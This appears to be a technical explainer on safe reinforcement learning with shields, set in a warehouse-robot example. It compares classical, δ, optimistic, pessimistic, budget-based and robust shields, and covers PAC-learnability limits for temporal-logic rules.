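| 1 | Belt 2, contaminated | The belt may carry the robot into the food area |
| 2 | Belt 1, contaminated | The belt may carry the robot to belt 2 |
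| 3 | Nothing | A contaminated robot in the hall can still go and wash |

Seven states remain. In the hall, a clean robot may go anywhere, including onto the belt. A robot that enters the hall from the chemicals cell may go back, stay or wash, but the shield blocks the move to belt 1. The shield allows that move once the robot has washed and returned to the hall.

The blocked move is two cells away from the food area. A filter that acted only at the entrance would be too late, because a robot on belt 2 may be unable to stop.

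### Why the shield is both safe and permissive

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that no policy can break the rule while the shield is active, and that the shield blocks an action only when necessary to prevent a violation.

If the robot starts in W, the shield keeps it safe. Every state in W has at least one allowed action, and every outcome of an allowed action is also in W. The robot therefore stays in W at every step, and W contains no violations. This argument makes no assumption about how the policy chooses its actions, so the guarantee holds from the first training step, when the network is still untrained.

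The other guarantee is that the shield never changes what a safe policy does. The shield blocks an action only if at least one possible outcome is outside W. From there, the environment can cause a violation within finitely many steps, whatever the robot does. If each step has a positive probability, a policy that takes the action has a positive probability of breaking the rule, which makes it unsafe when the tolerance is zero. A safe policy therefore never chooses a blocked action.

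The proof relies on the rule that any risk at all disqualifies an action, which lets the shield judge an action without knowing what the policy would do in other situations. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that once some risk is acceptable, no shield can in general have both guarantees.

The guarantee that a shield won't interfere with safe policies also depends on the model. Suppose a sensor switches the belt off whenever a robot is on it, but the engineer doesn't know this. A contaminated robot could then safely drive onto belt 1 and back, but the shield would still block it. Alshiekh and colleagues prove only that the blocked action would be unsafe in some environment that fits the model.

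### Learning with a shield

A shield can give the learner a list of allowed actions, or it can let the learner choose freely and replace blocked actions. With replacement, the learned policy may still propose unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay on after training. If the learner can observe the shield's state, the shielded environment is an ordinary Markov decision process, and algorithms that converge in such processes also converge here.

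Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields in several simulations. In one, a robot on a 9-by-9 grid had to avoid walls and could not stay on a bomb for more than two consecutive steps. Computing that shield took 2 seconds. Across all the tests, the shielded learners did at least as well as the unshielded ones, and in most they learned faster. The models of the grid worlds were exact, but an exact model of a warehouse would be hard to build.

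### Which rules fit

A shield can enforce any safety property that a finite automaton can check, provided that the robot has some way to satisfy it. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *RECREG*, call these regular safety properties and note that they include every safety property that LTL can express. The collision ban needs an automaton with two states, and the order rule needs three. The shift budget needs 302, one for each number of seconds used from 0 to 300 and one for a violation. An automaton can also check rules about repeated actions. *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example that an agent must not choose a certain action in three consecutive states, which an automaton can check by counting to three.

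Automata can express slightly more than LTL, as Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*. Suppose a warning light must be on at every even-numbered step and may be on or off at the others. An automaton can check this by alternating between two states, but no LTL formula about the light can express this requirement.

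Checking some safety properties takes more memory than any finite automaton has. For instance, "never deliver more drums than customers have ordered" is a safety property because the robot breaks it at a definite moment, but checking it requires keeping count of open orders, and that count can grow without limit. If the ordering system accepts at most 10 open orders, a finite automaton can check the rule.

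A shield cannot express the average limit, because no single history violates it. A shield could ban all falls off the dock, but this would be stricter than the probability limit.

### Why the recurring duty does not fit

The automaton for □◇charger, the requirement to keep returning to the charger, has no violated state. The construction therefore has nothing to remove, and the resulting shield allows every action.

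A more sophisticated shield could not solve this problem. Consider a policy that stays away from the charger for n hours and then visits it every hour. This policy fulfils the duty however large n is, so a shield that leaves safe policies alone must not interfere with it. But a robot that never returns to the charger behaves the same way for the first n hours. Because this holds for every n, the shield can never intervene.

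A shield may be able to enforce only part of a larger mission. Manganaris and colleagues describe a robot that must visit two offices infinitely often, stay out of the conference room while it is busy, and visit the break room at least once. A shield can enforce only the conference-room rule, because the other two requirements are liveness properties.

An engineer can replace the recurring duty with a safety property, such as the four-hour deadline. With one-second steps, the automaton needs about 14,400 states to count the time since the last visit. The deadline is stricter than the duty, since a robot that sometimes returns after five hours fulfils the duty but misses the deadline.

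Another option is to block actions that could make the duty impossible. The engineer marks as violations all states from which the robot cannot get back to the charger, for example because its battery is too low or a door has locked behind it. This doesn't reject any policy that fulfils the duty with probability 1. However, a robot can obey the new rule forever without returning if it switches itself off in the hall with enough charge left for the way back.

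If the battery also drains while the robot waits, the rule becomes much stronger, because the robot can then stay within range of the charger only by returning before its charge runs out. This deadline holds as long as nothing blocks the robot's way.

### What the engineer has to supply

Alshiekh and colleagues say the main downside of shielding is that it needs a model. The engineer has to know that the belt can run, but not how often. If the model left out the belt's motion, the shield would let a contaminated robot drive onto the belt.

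The guarantee no longer applies once the real environment does something the model excludes. In Alshiekh and colleagues' construction, the shield then allows every action, because any departure from the model counts as a win for the robot in the game. A real warehouse would need a different response, such as an emergency stop.

The model must also be finite, but positions and speeds are continuous. The engineer groups them into cells, and the shield must assume the worst point in each cell. Suppose a robot moving at 6 m/s needs 9 m to stop. If one cell covers distances of 8 to 10 m from the wall, the shield must treat the whole cell as unsafe at that speed, even though a robot 9.5 m away could stop in time.

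Smaller cells reduce this loss, but the number of states grows quickly, as it does with the grids in reachability analysis. The memory for the rules multiplies that number by 2 for the order rule and by another 301 for the shift budget. Leaving out irrelevant detail greatly reduces the number of states. In a driving simulation by Alshiekh and colleagues, the shield's only input was which side of the car had a wall less than 60 pixels away, and computing the shield took 2 seconds.

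### When every action carries a small risk

A classical shield treats a risk of one in a million the same as a risk of one in two. Suppose people in the warehouse sometimes bump into the robot, and a bump can push it into any neighbouring cell, whatever it is doing. A bump could push a contaminated robot from the hall onto the belt, so the program removes the contaminated hall state in round 3. It removes the chemicals cell next, because a bump could push the robot from there into the hall, and then the clean hall, because a bump could push the robot into the chemicals cell. By round 8 no states are left, and the robot has no allowed action even if it starts clean.

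This result is correct, because no policy in this warehouse can keep the order rule with probability 1. But it leaves the engineer with a robot that cannot do anything. Heck and colleagues note that classical shields may block most actions for this reason, even though they never interfere with a safe policy. The engineer can leave bumps out of the model, but then the guarantee holds only until somebody bumps into the robot. Alternatively, the engineer can accept a small probability of violation.

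### RECREG: history-dependent rules without a known model

Goodall and Belardinelli's framework, RECREG, allows a small probability of violation. The user chooses ε, the highest acceptable probability of ever breaking the rule. The rule can depend on history, and the framework can be used even if the environment's transition probabilities are unknown.

RECREG also combines the environment with the rule's automaton, but it trains two policies on the result. The task policy maximises reward, and the backup policy minimises the probability of ever reaching a violated state. At each step, the task policy proposes an action, and RECREG estimates how likely a violation would be if the robot took this action and then followed the backup policy. If the estimate is below the risk allowance for that step, the robot takes the proposed action. Otherwise the backup policy chooses the action. The allowances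 for all steps must add up to at most ε, so for an episode of T steps the simplest choice is ε/T per step. If the belt in the small warehouse hardly ever runs, RECREG might let a contaminated robot onto it.

RECREG has three modes, which differ in how they obtain the estimate:

- The exact mode knows all transition probabilities and keeps to the limit from the start of training.
- The model-based mode estimates the probabilities from experience.
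- The model-free mode learns the risk of each action directly.

All three assume that looking a fixed number of steps ahead is enough to show whether an action is too risky. Goodall and Belardinelli give the example of a car that is too close to an obstacle to stop and will hit it within a bounded time. Users who don't know how many steps are needed can increase the number until the results are safe enough.

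The guarantee for the model-based mode also requires the learner to try every action in every state many times, including the dangerous ones. For a 15-by-15 grid with the paper's settings, the formula in the proof requires about 200 billion tries of each action in each state. The experiments ran for minutes to hours at no more than a few thousand steps per second, so they made far fewer. The evidence for the learned modes therefore comes from the measured results.

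One test on this grid used a rule with a 22-state automaton. After entering a cell marked B, the agent had to reach a cell marked M and stay there for two steps, all within 10 steps. Goodall and Belardinelli compared RECREG with ProbShield, an earlier shield that also needs the transition probabilities, and with several learning methods that don't. Each figure below is an average over the last 100 episodes of ten training runs.

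| Method | Transition probabilities | Episodes without a violation | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| RECREG, exact | Known | 99.7% | 26.3 |
| ProbShield | Known | 98.5% | 19.0 |
| RECREG, model-based | Estimated | 99.6% | 23.2 |
| RECREG, model-free | Not used | 97.9% | 26.5 |
| Lagrangian policy search (TRPO-Lag) | Not used | 97.9% | 21.3 |
| CPO | Not used | 97.4% | 11.3 |
| Q-learning with a fixed penalty | Not used | 94.7% | 22.4 |
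| Q-learning without a safety rule | Not used | 0% | 32.7 |

The paper gives the required share of safe episodes as 99% in its results but 97.5% in its description of the environment. Only the exact and model-based modes of RECREG reach 99%. TRPO-Lag, ProbShield and the model-free mode of RECREG also pass at 97.5%.

Knowing the transition probabilities mattered more in a small version of Pacman with 8,124 states, where the agent had to collect food and avoid a ghost in at least 99% of episodes. The exact mode was safe in 99.7% of episodes and almost always got the food. The model-free mode was safe in only 89.4%. The model-based mode was safe in 98.4% but collected the food in only about 6%.

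For larger environments, Goodall and Belardinelli use DreamerV3, a learning system that trains a neural network to predict the results of actions. They tested this version on the Atari game Seaquest, in which a submarine rescues divers. One rule required the submarine to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. DreamerV3 without a safety rule had a violation rate of 0.0018, and RECREG reduced it to 0.00025 with a similar game score. Goodall and Belardinelli's earlier shielding method did about equally well, with a rate of 0.0002. The formal guarantee holds for this version only if the network's predictions are accurate enough.

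## Can a shield enforce a limit on probability?

A shield that tolerates no violations can check each action separately. A shield that enforces the probability limit, a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fall per shift, must allow some risky actions and block others. RECREG does this by giving each step its own small allowance of risk, but this excludes many policies that meet the limit. Heck and colleagues asked whether a shield could make every policy meet the limit without changing any policy that already does.

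### Blocking actions that raise the risk too much

Jansen and colleagues introduced the δ-shield in 2020 as a practical way to allow some risk. Let V_min(s) be the lowest probability of ever failing that any policy can achieve from state s. Let Q_min(s, a) be the probability of failing if the robot takes action a now and acts as safely as possible afterwards. The δ-shield allows a if

δ · Q_min(s, a) ≤ V_min(s)

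where δ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.5, an action may at most double the lowest achievable risk. If the proposed action fails this test, the shield restricts the robot to the safest actions.

An example from Heck and colleagues, adapted here to the loading dock, shows the problem. The robot passes three points. At each of the first two, it can take a shortcut along the edge, with a 10% chance of falling, or a detour with no risk. At the third, the only route also carries a 10% chance of falling. The limit on the chance of falling during the whole trip is 20%.

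The lowest achievable risk is 0.1 at every point. Taking the first shortcut and then acting safely gives a risk of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, which is less than double the minimum, so the shield with δ = 0.5 allows it. The calculation is the same at the second point, so the shield allows that shortcut too. A robot that takes both falls with probability 0.271, which exceeds the limit, although either shortcut alone would have stayed within it. The shield allows both because it compares each action only with the safest alternative at that moment and doesn't track the risk already taken.

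The test can fail even when there is only one decision. Suppose the limit is 0.1, the safest action has a risk of 0.1 and another has a risk of 0.14. The shield allows the second action even though its risk exceeds the limit. If instead the safest action has no risk and the other has a risk of 0.1, every policy meets the limit, but the shield blocks the riskier action because no multiple of zero reaches 0.1.

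The warehouse robot has this last problem because it can avoid all risk of falling by staying off the dock. V_min is therefore 0, and the δ-shield blocks everything that a classical shield would block. An additive version limits the increase in risk instead of the ratio. But if the limit is 0.0001 per action and the robot adds that much risk at every step of a shift, its probability of falling is about 94%.

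### Why no shield can have both guarantees

Heck and colleagues define two guarantees. Under strong safety, every policy meets the limit once the shield has corrected it. Under strong permissiveness, the shield leaves every policy that already meets the limit unchanged. A classical shield provides both. For any limit strictly between 0 and 1, they give a small environment where no shield can provide both.

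In the dock version, a coin flip sends the robot to the north dock or the south dock. At either dock, it can act safely or take an action that certainly ends in a fall. The limit on the probability of a fall is 0.5.

| Policy | At the north dock | At the south dock | Probability of a fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Fatal action | Safe action | 0.5 |
| B | Safe action | Fatal action | 0.5 |
| C | Fatal action | Fatal action | 1 |

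Suppose a shield had both guarantees. Policies A and B both meet the limit, so the shield must allow the fatal action at the north dock under A and at the south dock under B. When policy C's coin sends the robot north, the shield observes exactly what it would under A, and when the coin sends it south, exactly what it would under B. The shield must therefore allow the fatal action in both cases. Policy C runs unchanged and always ends in a fall, which contradicts strong safety.

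The proof holds regardless of computing power or how much history the shield stores. Enforcing the limit would require information about what the policy would have done at the other dock, and no record of the actual run contains it. The same result holds for the robot's limit of 0.001 if the coin flip happens in only 0.2% of shifts and nothing dangerous happens in the rest.

A Lagrangian method avoids this obstacle because it evaluates the policy as a whole. It runs the policy many times, so its data include visits to both docks. With a cost of 1 for the first fall in a shift, the expected costs of A, B and C are 0.5, 0.5 and 1, so a limit of 0.5 correctly allows A and B and excludes C. However, unlike a shield with strong safety, which covers every policy, the method does not prevent the robot from running policy C during training. The multiplier learned for one policy also offers no protection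 if somebody later installs a different one.

### Assuming the best or the worst about the other branches

A shield can replace the missing information with an assumption. Heck and colleagues construct an optimistic shield, which assumes the policy acts as safely as possible in the branches that did not occur, and a pessimistic shield, which assumes it acts as dangerously as possible there.

Both work with the policy's choice d, meaning the probabilities it assigns to the available actions, so they can also handle policies that randomise. Q_min(s, d) averages Q_min over these probabilities. The optimistic shield adds up how far the choices so far have raised the lowest achievable risk:

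incurred risk = Σ Pr(hₖ) · (Q_min(sₖ, dₖ) − V_min(sₖ))

Here hₖ is the history up to step k, and Pr(hₖ) is its probability given the choices made. The shield allows a choice as long as the sum, including that choice, is at most the limit minus V_min(s₀). After that, it allows only the safest actions.

The pessimistic shield uses V_max, the highest probability of failure that any policy could cause, and Q_max, the corresponding value after a particular choice. It adds up how far the choices so far have lowered the worst case:

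incurred safety = Σ Pr(hₖ) · (V_max(sₖ) − Q_max(sₖ, dₖ))

It allows a choice outside the safest actions only if this sum is at least V_max(s₀) minus the limit.

In the three-point example with a limit of 0.2, suppose the policy tosses a fair coin at the first point to choose between the shortcut and the detour.

- For the optimistic shield, the spare risk is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. With the safest behaviour afterwards, the shortcut gives a total risk of 0.19 and the detour 0.1, an average of 0.145. The incurred risk is 0.045, so the shield allows the coin toss.
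- For the pessimistic shield, the worst case is 0.271, so the policy must first lower it by 0.071. With the most dangerous behaviour afterwards, the shortcut gives 0.271 and the detour 0.19, an average of 0.2305. The incurred safety is only 0.0405, so the shield replaces the coin toss with the detour.

The detour lowers the worst case by 0.081, which is enough to meet the limit. After that, the pessimistic shield allows any action, and the robot's total risk is 0.19 even if it takes the second shortcut.

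The optimistic shield fails if the policy always takes the second shortcut after its coin toss. The robot takes the first shortcut and survives with probability 0.45, so the second shortcut adds 0.45 × 0.09 = 0.0405 and brings the incurred risk on that branch to 0.0855. A robot that took the detour reaches an incurred risk of 0.09. Both are below 0.1, so the shield never intervenes, but the policy's total risk is 0.2305. Either branch would have been acceptable if the policy had been careful in the other.

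The optimistic shield keeps strong permissiveness but has a weak safety guarantee, which is only that the choices along the observed path are consistent with some policy that meets the limit. In the example with two docks, it allows the fatal action at both. The pessimistic shield keeps strong safety but has a weak permissiveness guarantee, which is that it blocks a choice only if the choices so far are consistent with some policy that breaks the limit. It blocks both fatal actions in the example, so policies A and B cannot run. When the limit is 0, both shields are identical to the classical one.

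### Deciding where the risk may go

The pessimistic shield is stricter than necessary at the two docks. A shield could allow the fatal action at the north dock, block it at the south dock, and still keep every policy within the limit. Heck and colleagues call a safe shield saturated if allowing any further policy would make it unsafe. A saturated shield always exists, and usually there are many.

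For the two docks, there is one for every number p between 0 and 1. It allows the fatal action at the north dock with probability at most p and at the south dock with probability at most 1 − p. The total risk is then at most 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5. (The paper's printed example puts the limit of 1 − p on the safe action at the second dock. This must be a slip, because with p = 1 the shield would allow both fatal actions.)

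With p = 1, only policy A can run. With p = 0, only policy B can, and with p = 0.5, neither can run unchanged. The requirement does not favor any of these shields, so someone has to decide which dock gets the risk. A saturated shield therefore enforces a stricter specification than the probability limit, even though nobody can relax that shield any further.

Heck and colleagues give no algorithm that computes a complete saturated shield, but they show how to approach one using records of what an agent tends to do:

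1. Start with a shield that allows only the safest actions.
2. Take a history and the agent's next choice from the records, and add this pair to what the shield allows.
3. Compute the highest risk that any policy could cause under the enlarged shield. If it exceeds the limit, remove the pair again.
4. Continue with the next pair.

The order of the records affects which actions the shield accepts. If a fatal action at the north dock comes first, the shield accepts it and must later reject the one at the south dock. An engineer should therefore put the most useful choices first.

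The offline version builds the shield from existing records. The online version starts without records and updates the shield between episodes, so it blocks a risky choice the first time the agent proposes it and may allow it from the next episode on. Updating the shield during an episode would be unsafe. A robot at the north dock would immediately get permission for the fatal action, because the shield had not yet allowed anything at the south dock. If the coin had sent the robot south, it would have got permission there for the same reason, so Policy C could run unchanged.

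A memoryless shield decides from the current state alone. It needs less data because a decision about one state applies to every history that ends there. But it doesn't take into account whether a robot took the first shortcut, so it cannot allow a second only to robots that skipped the first.

### How the shields performed

Heck and colleagues tested the shields in four simulated environments: a slippery corridor with a pit, a device that must serve requests before its battery runs out, and drone deliveries on a small and a large grid. Each test used a greedy agent that ignored safety, a timid agent trained to prefer safe choices, or an agent that acted at random. The table shows results for the greedy agent under a limit of 0.2, in the three environments where it would exceed the limit without a shield. Each cell gives the probability of failure and the share of the agent's choices that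 the shield allowed.

| Shield | Battery device | Small drone grid | Large drone grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.479 | 0.240 | 0.912 |
| Classical | 0, 77% | 0, 21% | 0, 16% |
| Additive δ-shield | 0.479, 100% | 0.240, 100% | 0.139, 92% |
| Optimistic | 0.165, 100% | 0.242, 100% | 0.586, 97% |
| Pessimistic | 0, 77% | 0, 21% | 0, 16% |
| Constructed offline | 0.097, 91% | 0.200, 66% | 0.200, 74% |
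| Constructed online | 0.062, 87% | 0.160, 54% | 0.197, 73% |
| Constructed, memoryless | 0.155, 92% | 0.054, 24% | 0, 16% |

In every environment some policy could avoid failure completely, so the original δ-shield behaved exactly like the classical one. The additive version tended to allow either almost everything or almost nothing. On the large grid it met the limit and allowed more than any constructed shield, but on the battery device it left the agent's behavior unchanged even when the limit was 0.01.

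The pessimistic shield was almost indistinguishable from the classical one. The constructed shields met the limit and were usually much more permissive. The online version came close to the offline version without needing records in advance.

The failure probabilities are not all comparable, because the optimistic, pessimistic and online figures come from simulated 50-step episodes, while the others come from exact calculations without a time limit. This probably explains why the battery device seems to fail less often with the optimistic shield than with the additive one, even though both allowed nearly all of the agent's choices. The optimistic shield's figure of 0.165 is therefore weak evidence that it met the limit for that device.

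A shield that loses strong permissiveness can block choices even when the agent already meets the limit. On the small drone grid, the timid agent failed with a probability of only 0.014, so it needed no correction under a limit of 0.05. The offline shield still blocked about 14% of its choices, and the classical shield blocked 45%. With the random agent on the same grid, the offline and online shields allowed only slightly more than the classical one, probably because this agent seldom repeats a history. The memoryless shield did better there.

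In most cases, 40,000 recorded steps were enough to build a permissive shield whose share of allowed choices was close to its final value. Even the online shield handled at least 700 decisions per second. But unlike a classical shield, all of these shields need the exact transition probabilities.

### Declaring the risk in advance

The impossibility proof depends on the shield not knowing what the policy would do at the other dock. The agent could simply tell it. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, present a shield that works this way, again for known transition probabilities. The agent carries a risk budget, which starts at the limit. With each action, it declares a budget for every state that might come next. The shield accepts the action and the declaration if they satisfy two conditions:

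- The average of the declared budgets, weighted by the probabilities of the next states, is at most the present budget.
- No declared budget is below the lowest achievable risk in that state.

In the two-dock example, the robot starts with a budget of 0.5. Before the coin flip, policy A assigns a budget of 1 to the north dock and 0 to the south dock, and policy B does the reverse. Each policy's budgets average 0.5, so the shield allows both policies. Policy C would need a budget of 1 at both docks, so the shield blocks it because the average would be 1.

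The safety proof relies on the average budget across all possible runs, which starts at or below the limit and never rises. The lowest achievable risk after a fall is 1, so the budget in that state must be 1. The probability of having fallen can therefore never exceed the limit.

This does not contradict the theorem of Heck and colleagues, because their shields receive only the history and the current choice. Here the shield also receives a commitment made before the coin flip. The learner must therefore learn good declarations as well as good actions.

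The budget also works when the policy randomises. In the example with three points, a robot that takes the first shortcut must reserve 0.1 × 1 of its 0.2 budget for a possible fall. This leaves 0.1 for the 90% of cases in which it doesn't fall, so its budget at the second point is 0.1 / 0.9, or about 0.111. The safest continuation requires 0.1 and the second shortcut requires 0.19, so the robot may take the second shortcut with a probability of up to about 12%.

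### When the probabilities are unknown

Few warehouse operators know the exact transition probabilities. *ProSh* (2025) uses similar budgets without a known model, but they limit expected discounted cost instead of the probability of failure. The average budget after a step is about equal to the current one, and from every state some policy can keep the expected discounted cost roughly within the remaining budget.

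A different approach is to learn a range for each probability and plan for the worst values in it. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, do this in three steps:

1. Try every action in every state many times in a simulator, and compute a confidence interval for the probability of each possible next state. Make the intervals wide enough that all of them together contain the true values with a chosen confidence, such as 95%.
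2. Combine the environment with the automaton of the safety rule. For each combined state, compute an upper bound on the lowest achievable risk when an adversary picks the worst probabilities within the intervals. Then build the budget shield, but require the average of the declared budgets to stay within the present budget for every set of probabilities in the intervals.
3. Train an ordinary learning algorithm, here PPO, with the shield active.

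If the intervals contain the true probabilities, every policy that the shield accepts meets the limit during and after training. The confidence level applies to all the intervals together, so in the 5% of cases where at least one is wrong, the proof guarantees nothing for any shift, however small the limit is.

The method makes three main assumptions: the safety-relevant part of the environment has finitely many states, the simulator has the same probabilities as the real building, and the engineer knows either which transitions can occur or a minimum probability for those that do. The first step includes dangerous actions, so that step is unsuitable for a real warehouse floor.

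Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also prove that the best policy under the shield approaches the best safe policy as the intervals shrink. For tasks without discounting, their bound on the lost reward can be extremely loose because it contains a constant for which their conservative formula gives a value above 10³⁰⁰ on a 15-by-15 grid with slippery moves. The safety guarantee does not depend on this bound.

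The implementation is more restrictive than the theory. It sets the budget for each possible next state by adding the same spare amount to that state's lowest achievable risk, up to a maximum of 1, whereas the theory lets the agent declare any valid budgets. The robot would get a budget of 0.5 at each of the two docks, so it could take the fatal action with a probability of at most 0.5 at either one. Policies A and B, which the full method allows, could not run unchanged.

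The tests used two versions each of Pacman, a media-streaming task and a grid with bombs. The permitted probability of a violation ranged from 0.01 to 0.5, and the number of trials per state and action from 10 to 20,000. One version of the robust shield was given the possible transitions, and the other was given only their minimum probability. Two baselines used the 2025 shield, one with the true probabilities and one with simple estimates from the same samples.

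With few trials, the intervals were sometimes too wide for any robust shield to exist, as in the version of Pacman with slippery moves. Wherever a robust shield existed, the measured results met the required probability. As the number of trials grew, the robust shield's rewards rose from low levels towards those of the baseline that used the true probabilities. The shield based on simple estimates often earned high rewards early, but it frequently broke the limit at small and moderate sample sizes, for example in Pacman.

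The experimental results are weaker evidence of safety than the proof. Each evaluation used 15 episodes, and the paper averages over three training runs, for a total of 45 episodes. Even if none of these had a violation, they would only show with 95% confidence that the violation rate is below about 6%, which is not enough to confirm a limit of 1%.

The warehouse robot's limit of 0.001 would require much more data. Suppose the model has 10,000 possible transitions, and the robot tries a move along the dock edge 20,000 times without falling. If all the intervals must hold at once with 95% confidence, the upper bound on the chance of a fall would still be about 0.00065 per move. In the worst case, two such moves in a shift would exceed the limit, so the shield would have to keep the robot away from the edge almost entirely.

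## Which rules over time can be learned with a guarantee?

After 20,000 trials of a move along the dock edge, a robust shield still had to allow for a fall risk of about 0.00065 per move. More trials would lower that figure enough for an eight-hour shift. But a rule such as the recurring duty has no time limit, so even a tiny risk per move makes a failure almost certain eventually. For such rules, no fixed number of trials is enough in every environment.

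### Turning a formula into a reward

Reinforcement learning needs a reward at each step, but an LTL formula can only be evaluated on a whole trajectory. The usual solution is to translate the formula into an automaton, add the automaton's state to the policy's input, and give a reward whenever the automaton is in an accepting state. For the recurring duty, the robot gets a reward of 1 each time it arrives at the charger.

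With a discount factor, the policy with the highest expected discounted reward may not be the one most likely to satisfy the formula. Suppose a short route to the charger takes 10 steps and wrecks the robot 1% of the time, while a long route takes 20 steps and is safe. A robot that always takes the short route is eventually wrecked, so it satisfies the formula with probability 0. With γ = 0.99, however, the short route has a value of about 8.6 and the long route only 4.5. With γ = 0.9999, the values are about 90 and 500, so the learner correctly chooses the long route. The long route has the higher value only when γ is above about 0.999, and this threshold depends on the 1% risk, which the learner does not know in advance.

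*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) presents a reward structure for which the policy that maximizes expected discounted reward also maximizes the probability of satisfying the formula. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions. If they are continuous, the robot may need infinitely many steps to reach the part of the environment where it stays forever, and guarantees for that case are still an open problem.

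### The formula as a goal or as a constraint

Most of these methods treat the formula as the goal and maximise the probability of satisfying it. This works when the formula describes the robot's whole task. If the formula leaves out deliveries, a warehouse robot can satisfy both the recurring duty and the order rule with probability 1 by staying on its charger and delivering no parcels.

If the formula is a constraint, the robot also has a separate reward or cost. *Policy Optimization with Linear Temporal Logic Constraints* (2022) gives an algorithm for unknown environments that looks for the policies most likely to satisfy the formula and returns one with the lowest cost among them. Cost only breaks ties, so if some policy satisfies the formula with certainty, the algorithm rejects one that satisfies it 99.99% of the time, however much lower its cost. The paper describes its assumptions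 as strong, but notes that model-free methods, which assume less, largely ignore the cost.

### How soon the verdict is certain

Whether a learner can have a guarantee depends on how much of a trajectory it must see to tell whether the formula is satisfied. Yang and colleagues use three classes from a standard hierarchy of LTL formulas.

| Class | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Finite-horizon | The verdict is certain after a fixed number of steps H | No collision in the next 28,800 steps |
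| Safety | Every violation shows up after finitely many steps | No collision ever |
| Guarantee | Every success shows up after finitely many steps | Visit the charger at least once |

The finite-horizon formulas are exactly those in both of the other classes. The order rule is in the safety class and becomes finite-horizon if it applies to only one shift. The recurring duty is in none of the three, because no finite history can prove either that the robot has fulfilled it or that the robot has broken it.

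Yang and colleagues ask whether a learner can be probably approximately correct (PAC). The user chooses an accuracy ε and a failure probability δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner must return a policy whose chance of satisfying the formula is within ε of the best possible. The number of samples it needs may depend on ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the transition probabilities, since the learner doesn't know them.

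They prove that a learner can meet this standard in every environment if and only if the formula is finite-horizon. This holds even if the learner has a simulator that lets it try any action from any state.

### Two buildings that look the same

The proof uses two mirror-image environments. In a warehouse version, the robot is in a lift with two buttons and must press one at each step. One button takes it to the charger room with probability p, and the other drops it into the cellar with probability p. Otherwise it stays in the lift. The robot can never leave the charger room or the cellar, except by resetting to the lift during training. A second building is identical except that the two buttons are swapped.

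The rule is "eventually reach the charger". A robot satisfies it with probability 1 if it always presses the right button, however small p is, and with probability 0 if it always presses the wrong one. But the learner doesn't know which building it is in.

Until a button works, the two buildings produce exactly the same data, so the learner must choose its policy in the same way in both. No policy is close to optimal in both, so in at least one building the learner chooses badly at least half the time.

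The probability that N presses reveal nothing is (1 − p)ᴺ. For p equal to one in a million, 100,000 presses reveal nothing about 90% of the time, so in one of the buildings the learner fails at least 45% of the time. To keep the failure probability at or below δ, it needs

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

presses. For δ = 0.05, that is about 2.3 million presses if p is one in a million and 2.3 billion if p is one in a billion. Whatever number of presses the learner settles on, there is a pair of buildings for which it is too small.

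The rule "never reach the cellar" cannot be learned with such a guarantee either, for the same reason. An agent that presses the right button never reaches the cellar, while one that presses the wrong button eventually does with probability 1. So even the simplest kind of safety property, such as the collision ban without a time limit, has no such guarantee.

A time limit removes the problem because very rare events no longer matter. Suppose the rule covers one shift of 28,800 presses, and an error of 1 percentage point is acceptable. If p is below about 1 in 2.9 million, even the wrong button leads to the cellar in less than 1% of shifts, so either button is acceptable. With about 8.6 million presses, the learner can detect any larger p with 95% confidence.

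Yang and colleagues extend the argument to all other formulas by looking for a repeating sequence of events that satisfies the formula but can turn into a violation at any point, or that violates it but can still come to satisfy it. For the recurring duty, the robot keeps visiting the charger but could leave at any time and never return. The researchers then label the states of the two environments so that satisfying the formula requires choosing the right button.

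The theorem limits what a robot can learn from data, not what the formula can state or what a shield can enforce with a correct model. For example, an engineer who knows which button leads to the cellar can block that button before the robot first presses it. Even for a finite-horizon rule, a PAC guarantee allows the learned policy to break the rule with probability ε, and it allows the learner to break the rule many times while collecting data.

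Yang and colleagues also tested existing LTL learning algorithms. In one test, they used the two-action environment with p between 0.1 and 0.001 and up to 100,000 samples. For each p, the chance of learning a near-optimal policy rose from 0 to 1 as the number of samples grew, but smaller values of p required far more samples. Someone who doesn't know p therefore can't tell how likely a given run is to have learned a near-optimal policy.

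### Ways round the theorem

Each way round the theorem changes the rule, adds knowledge about the environment or accepts a weaker guarantee.

| Change | What the engineer supplies | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Set a deadline | A number of steps | Any guarantee after the deadline |
| Assume a smallest transition probability | A lower bound on p | Environments with rarer events |
| Discount the future | A discount factor | Most of the weight of late violations |
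| Use a model | The possible outcomes of each action | Protection against anything the model omits |
| Accept whatever accuracy the data allow | A time budget | Any accuracy fixed in advance |

The last option can give the user no useful guarantee. Yang and colleagues mention an algorithm that returns a policy together with the ε it can guarantee, but this ε may be 1, which every policy satisfies.

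A lower bound on the transition probabilities helps in the lift as it did with blockages in the aisle. If both buttons work at least once in a million presses on average, about 3 million presses are enough to identify them with 95% confidence. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-regular Objectives in MDPs* (2023) gives an algorithm that covers all LTL formulas and the slightly larger class of rules that Büchi automata and similar machines can express, but it also relies on extra knowledge, in the form of one parameter beyond the usual ones. According to the paper, a small change in a transition probability can greatly change the chance of satisfying such a rule, so choosing a sufficient number of samples requires some knowledge of these probabilities.

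In *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023) give a precise reason why discounting works. They call an objective uniformly continuous if, for every ε > 0, there is a number of steps H such that any two trajectories with the same first H steps have scores within ε of each other. They prove that every such objective is PAC-learnable, although the number of samples needed may be very large.

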